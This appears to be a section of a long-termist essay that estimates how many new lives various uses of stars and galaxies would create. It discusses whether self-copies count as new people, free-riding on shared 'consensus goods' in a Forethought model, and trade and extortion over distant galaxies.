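The estimates in this table are original and very rough. They use Bostrom's 2003 figures, which imply that a computer running on one star's energy could support 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵ human minds.

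| Use | New lives |
|---|---|
| Fuel stores | None |
| Computing for living people | None, or about 8 × 10¹⁸ if it includes simulated people |
| Self-copies | Up to 10²⁵ per star, if a copy is a new person |
| Monuments | None |
| Defensive reserves | None, or 10 million with a garrison of 1,000 at each of the 10,000 nearest stars |
| Idle claims | None |

Fuel stores, monuments and idle claims need machines but no inhabitants. Inhabitants would use up the fuel and might dispute the claim. An owner who only wants to keep a rival away from a star can leave a probe there and leave the starlight unused. A human garrison could rebel, so most owners would probably automate their defences too.

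Computing is harder to judge because it depends on what people compute. Designing a medicine may not require simulating any minds, but testing it might require a detailed simulation of a patient. In the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect each person will be able to run billions of simulations of themselves, each reflecting for millions of years on what they really want. If everyone alive ran a billion of these for a million years each, there would be 8.3 × 10¹⁸ simulated people, and one star could power all the computing in about ten months. Anyone who thinks a sufficiently detailed simulation is conscious, as Bostrom assumed, should count these as lives.

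People might also want digital servants. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that self-interested people could create poor or even bad lives if they gained from doing so. They add that designers could make digital minds that never complain and that enjoy their servitude, though it might still be wrong. Running a thousand servants for each living person, or 8.3 trillion minds, would take less than a trillionth of the computing one star could power. An AI that served only its principals would have no reason of its own to make these lives good.

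Large families would not fill space either. If everyone alive had ten children, and each child used 10 kilowatts, the 83 billion children would need about one part in 460 billion of the Sun's output. Self-copies are the only use in the table that could fill galaxies with minds. The Sun alone could run about a quadrillion copies of each living person.

### Is a copy someone new?

If a copy is the same person as the original, a galaxy full of copies contains only people who are alive today. If a copy is someone new, an AI that counts only the interests of people alive today would treat it much like a monument, as something that one of those people wants to exist. A stored copy that starts to run only after the original has died raises fewer problems than copies that run side by side, because nobody else could claim to be that person.

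Philosophers discuss this as "fission", in which one person splits into two. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, imagines surgeons dividing Anna's brain and putting each half into a replica of her body. Both successors have her memories and character, and her stream of consciousness continues into each of them. The numbers below give the well-being in each stretch of life:

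| | No split | Uneven split | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, before any split | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| First successor | – | 90 | 60 |
| Second successor | – | 10 | 60 |

Person-affecting views give little or no weight to the happiness of "extra" people, so what they imply here depends on whether Anna's successors are extra. If both are, only Anna's own 80 or 10 counts, and splitting her is a mistake. But if only the first successor existed, most people would say that Anna had survived and had a better life than she would have had without the operation. As Parfit argued, it is hard to see how the other half's survival could make things worse for her.

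Calling only one successor extra would be arbitrary, since the two are alike. Counting each at half weight, as a compromise, gives the even split a value of 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, which is still less than 80. Yet the uneven split seems better for Anna than no split, and the even split seems better still because its total is higher and its benefits are more equal.

The remaining possibility is that neither successor is extra and both count in full. Thornley argues that the problems of the total view then return. It could be right to replace a wonderful life with a huge number of copies whose lives are barely worth living. It could also be right for eight billion people to give up nearly everything good in their lives for a tiny chance of 10¹⁷ good lives among their own distant successors. Thornley puts the smallest chance that would justify this at eight in ten million, but eight billion divided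 by 10¹⁷ is only eight in 100 million.

The dilemma is less serious for an AI that serves living people than for a moral theory, because the people who build the AI can specify whether it serves copies. They do have to choose, though, and the choice matters a lot. If copies count as their originals, the astronomical waste argument applies to living people too. The three galaxies that pass out of reach each year could have been used to run about 4 × 10²⁶ copies of every person alive. But those three are a tiny share of the 20 billion galaxies within reach, so someone who wanted as many copies as possible should still care more about safety than speed.

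#### How many shares a copied person gets

Copies also complicate any attempt to share resources equally. Some philosophers hold that if a person is going to split, both later people already exist and share one body until then. In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, Briggs and Nolan (2015) show what this view implies for someone trying to maximize total well-being. Six people are sharing a pie cut into six slices. The first slice gives whoever eats it 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice gives half as much as the one before. One of the six plans to split into a hundred people next week. Compared with one slice each, giving that person the whole pie takes 160 units from the other five, but it gives each of the hundred people already sharing the body 31 more, or 3,100 units in all.

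If everyone who will result from a person splitting already exists before the split, someone could claim a million shares of the galaxies by promising to make a million copies of themselves. Briggs and Nolan suggest that people who want to maximize well-being could add it up moment by moment instead of person by person, so that one body counts once until it splits. In *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, Noonan defends the view that both people exist before a split against the charge that it conflicts with everyday morality.

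Counting moment by moment does not help once the copies are running. Briggs and Nolan also imagine a machine that splits a person in two and leaves each successor with slightly more than half the original's well-being. At 51 percent, ten rounds produce 1,024 people who each have about 0.1 percent of the original's well-being, but their total is 22 percent higher than the original's. An AI that treated all copies as principals and added up their well-being would keep the machine running. *Strange Intelligence*, a draft announced in *New in Draft*, discusses "fission-fusion monsters", minds that can divide and merge at will. Such a mind could divide just before shares were handed out and merge again afterwards. Counting all of a person's copies as one owner, as *Contra AI 2040* suggests, would prevent this.

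Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, argues that personal identity doesn't matter morally at all. On the total view, it also makes no difference whether a copy is the same person as the original, because a happy copy adds as much well-being as a happy stranger. But on presentist standards, it matters whether a galaxy with 10³⁶ copies of one owner contains a single person or 10³⁶ new ones. Living people will disagree about which is right, and one useful test of their views is how much of their own life they would give up so that a copy could live.

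### When many people care a little

Few people are strictly selfish. Consensus goods, such as flourishing new societies, are things that many people value a little for moral reasons. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), by Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, argues that even very weak concern for such goods could determine how people use most of space.

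The idea goes back at least to the economist Milton Friedman, whose 1962 argument about poverty Forethought quotes. Poverty distressed Friedman, and he benefited equally from its relief no matter who paid for it. People like him might therefore all be willing to contribute if everyone else did, but not otherwise. In Forethought's version, a million people each own a galaxy, and each values copies of themselves a thousand times as much as consensus goods. Acting separately, they would all make copies. If they agreed to fund consensus goods instead, each would get a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, a thousandfold gain.

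#### The model

The full model has three kinds of goods. Basic goods, such as food and housing, matter a lot at first but soon add less. Self-copies matter only to the person copied, and consensus goods matter to everyone. Each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where *x* is the person's spending on basic goods, *y* is their spending on self-copies, and *g* is everyone's total spending on consensus goods, all in dollars. A dollar of self-copies is therefore worth 5 billion times as much to someone as a dollar of consensus goods. Total wealth is $100 trillion, and there are 10 billion people, except in the case where one dictator owns everything:

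| | Basic goods | Self-copies | Consensus goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dictator | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| The same people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

After someone has spent *x* dollars on basic goods, an extra dollar of them is worth 1 ÷ (2√*x*). This falls to 0.025, the value of a dollar of self-copies, when *x* reaches 400. The dictator therefore spends $400 on basic goods and everything else on copies. When people act separately, each has $10,000 and spends $400 on basic goods and $9,600 on copies.

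When people act together, everyone gives a dollar whenever one person does. Giving a dollar then brings $10 billion of consensus goods, which is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to the giver. That is twice the value of a dollar of copies, so nobody buys copies. Each person spends $100 on basic goods, the point at which another dollar of them is worth only 0.05, and the other $9,900 on consensus goods.

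Everyone prefers this result because the formula gives each person a utility of 10 + 495 = 505 in the group, compared with 20 + 240 = 260 acting separately. If the consensus goods are new societies, an AI that gives no independent weight to future people would still create enormous numbers of them, because its principals want it to.

#### How many people have to take part

Consensus goods get no funding unless at least 5 billion people, just over 60 percent of today's 8.3 billion, act together, because each person values a dollar given to these goods only a 5-billionth as much as a dollar kept. If a few thousand shareholders or officials with the same preferences were in control, they would spend nothing on new societies. Forethought thinks it quite plausible that people value a dollar kept a few thousand or a few million times as much as a dollar given, and somewhat plausible that the ratio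 is a few billion. It therefore favors spreading power widely, as long as people can still coordinate.

In the model, spending on consensus goods switches abruptly between all and nothing. If people cared a little less than half as much about them, even 10 billion people acting together would spend nothing on them, instead of $99 trillion. Above the threshold, caring more makes little difference. Forethought infers that how altruistic people are may matter less than which goals they share.

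### Why people might not pay

Each person does best by keeping their $10,000 while everyone else contributes, which would give them a utility of about 755, compared with 505 for those who contribute. Withholding their $9,900 would lower the value anyone gets from consensus goods by only about 50 billionths of a unit. Because everyone has the same incentive, nobody contributes.

Governments usually solve this problem with taxes. Mollerstrom, Strulov-Shlain and Taubinsky tested people's willingness to give in an online experiment with groups of 4 and 200. Voluntary giving fell significantly in the larger groups, but support for redistribution across the whole group did not. This is good evidence that people may vote for things they would not fund on their own, although the experiment tested redistribution within a group, not support for founding distant societies.

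Taxes also take money from people who don't value what the taxes fund, so Forethought looked for voluntary alternatives. People could sign a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, but one stubborn or irrational person could then block it. If only 90 percent have to sign, each person has a reason to hold out and let the others pay.

Forethought calculated how often such contracts would succeed if each signer pays $1 and 90 percent have to sign. With 1,000 people who value consensus goods 1 percent as much as self-copies, the contract succeeds about 33 percent of the time. With 100 million people who value them 0.1 percent as much, it succeeds 99 percent of the time. But if those 100 million value them only 0.001 percent as much, it succeeds 0.001 percent of the time, even though each person would get $900 worth of benefit for $1. In the $100 trillion example, acting together only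 doubles the value of each dollar, so such a contract would almost certainly fail.

More advanced technology might make free-riding easier. Someone who expected such an offer could alter their own mind to stop caring about the shared goal. The organizers would then leave that person out, and the others would contribute to the goal without them. If everyone did this, nobody would contribute.

An AI that served all living people jointly could avoid the problem by providing consensus goods directly from the common supply. If each person instead had their own AI and an equal share of the Sun, the AIs would face the same incentives as their owners and might be better at finding ways to avoid contributing.

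Forethought also considers a different kind of solution, evidential cooperation in large worlds. It depends on the universe, or a larger multiverse, containing huge numbers of agents who make decisions in similar ways. Someone who funds a consensus good then gains evidence that many of those agents are doing the same, even though they can't affect one another. This could persuade even a dictator to give, and nobody would gain by free-riding. But it works only for people who accept an unusual theory of rational choice and believe their decisions are correlated with those of distant agents. The paper's three authors disagree about how large the effect would be.

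### Preferences that change the result

The model assumes that people respond to prices. Today, people rarely give a much larger share of their income to charity after learning that some charities do far more good per dollar than they had thought. They behave as if they had a fixed budget for doing good. Forethought shows that people could behave this way if their selfish and moral sides bargained as equals and both valued spending according to the same kind of formula. Coordination would then not affect spending. If everyone gave 6 percent, as billionaires may do with their investment income, consensus goods would get $6 trillion in all three cases in the table.

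This would rule out the dramatic shift in the model but not large-scale settlement. Six percent of the 20 billion galaxies within reach is 1.2 billion, far more than enough for enormous numbers of new lives.

When returns diminish, spreading wealth can reduce spending on consensus goods. A dictator soon has all the personal luxuries they want, while 10 billion people acting separately each have their own wants to satisfy first. For some common utility functions, including those with square roots or logarithms, people acting together still spend more on consensus goods than a dictator would. But suppose everyone wants $1,000 of personal goods and no more, and would not give up any of it even if everyone else gave too. A dictator would then spend all but $1,000 of the $100 trillion on consensus goods, while the 10 billion people would first spend $10 trillion on themselves.

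#### Shared goals that create nothing good

People may also prefer to cooperate in smaller groups. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values a dollar spent on copies of themselves at 1 unit, a dollar spent on their nation at 0.01, and a dollar spent on consensus goods at 0.0001. Acting with a billion fellow nationalists makes each dollar worth 10 million units to them, while acting with all 10 billion people makes it worth only 1 million. People like this would settle space with new versions of their nation. A worldwide agreement might also favor humanlike minds, even if other minds could be happier with the same resources.

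Agreement is useful only when people share some goals but not all, because people with identical values would fund their goals without it and people with no shared goals would have nothing to agree on. Forethought worries that people might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave vast regions of space as nature preserves, which it thinks would have no value. People who love wild places would disagree, but a preserved galaxy would contain no more new lives than one that was claimed and left unused. Forethought doesn't expect bad or worthless goals to outweigh the benefits of cooperation, because most people's values are not directly opposed.

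### Dividing the galaxies

People who want different things can also trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that most people might be content to turn the Milky Way into a familiar kind of utopia, while a smaller group that holds the total view fills the other galaxies with happy lives. Both groups would get almost everything they want.

*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* describes a "common-sense utopia" that the first group might want. A hundred billion wonderfully happy people would live on Earth, or beyond it if they chose. At 10 kilowatts each, they would need about one part in 380 billion of the Sun's output. A group that wanted this could give up nearly all of the Milky Way too, apart from whatever it kept for security.

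Voluntary trade works only if people own what they trade. If people decide by majority vote how to use space, those content with one galaxy could stop others from using more, and Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that majorities might ban things a minority values highly. A majority that feared attack would have least reason to object to the most distant settlements. If settlers travel close to the speed of light, about 17.5 billion of the galaxies they can reach lie outside the return region. Settlers there could never harm anyone who stayed behind, as long as they didn't stop on the way.

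#### What a galaxy would sell for

Forethought's 2026 paper argues that people with satiable wants would sell most of their resources to people with linear preferences. People with linear preferences are more willing to take risks for larger rewards, for example by trading secure resources near Earth for distant ones that aliens may already occupy.

One group could value galaxies far more than the other. If resources were divided equally, each person would get 2.4 galaxies, with about 2 × 10²¹ times the energy of an equal share of the Sun. Someone who wanted as many copies of themselves as possible, and did not mind waiting, should trade nearly all their solar energy for another person's galaxies even if the chance of successfully using them were one in a billion. The seller might have no use for the galaxies, while doubling their share of the Sun would add 0.69 units of log utility.

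Sellers could not all expect such a good price. If one person in a thousand wanted to buy, the buyers' combined shares of the Sun would increase each seller's share by only about 0.1 percent. That increase is worth 0.001 units with log utility and almost nothing with curvature 2. Sellers might do better to ask for something scarce at home, such as land on Earth.

### Who the buyers would be

If no principal cares about future people, nobody will bid for a galaxy to fill it with new societies. Future people can't bid for themselves, and an AI that gives them no independent weight won't bid for them. The buyers would be people who want endless copies, monuments or galaxies to collect. If nobody has linear preferences, there may be no buyers, and distant galaxies would stay empty unless someone claimed them for security.

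But even a few principals who care about future people could change this. If nobody else wanted distant galaxies, they could buy most of them for very little. The price would rise if they had to compete with people who wanted copies or monuments. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists would then make up about 1 percent of that group. One percent of the reachable universe is about 200 million galaxies, enough for 2 × 10⁴⁴ minds at any one time by Bostrom's figures.

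This guess is very uncertain. Linear preferences about the far future are rare today, and altruists are unusually likely to have them. But many selfish people could become so rich that only their linear desires are left unsatisfied, and advice from superintelligent AI might lead others to adopt linear preferences. Either change would make altruists a smaller share of the buyers.

Trade among the buyers would usually bring smaller gains, because each side wants to use the same resources differently. At best, two equal owners could each double what they get by finding one use for both their galaxies that satisfies them both almost completely. Happy self-copies might come close to this. A buyer who wants copies and a buyer who holds the total view could both approve of a galaxy full of happy copies, so the second might pay the first to make the copies happier. They would still disagree if some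 other kind of mind could be happier on less energy.

#### Threats

The same bargaining could lead to extortion. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so she threatens to mistreat them unless he gives her some of his resources. Even a few threats, if carried out, could ruin the result. If suffering counts 100 times as heavily as happiness, using 1 percent of resources to cause suffering would outweigh the good from the rest.

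Forethought adds that groups with shared goals may be easier to threaten, because one threat can target something they all care about. It does not expect this to make such groups worse off overall, but people who care most about preventing suffering would bear more of the risk and get less of the benefit.

Threatening to create miserable strangers would not work on principals who don't care about new people. Their indifference protects their resources from such extortion, but not the potential victims, because an AI serving these principals would have no reason to stop the suffering. Living people who regard copies as themselves would be much more vulnerable. Anyone who stole the record of such a person's brain could threaten to run miserable copies of that person, and every backup stored around another star would be another record to guard.
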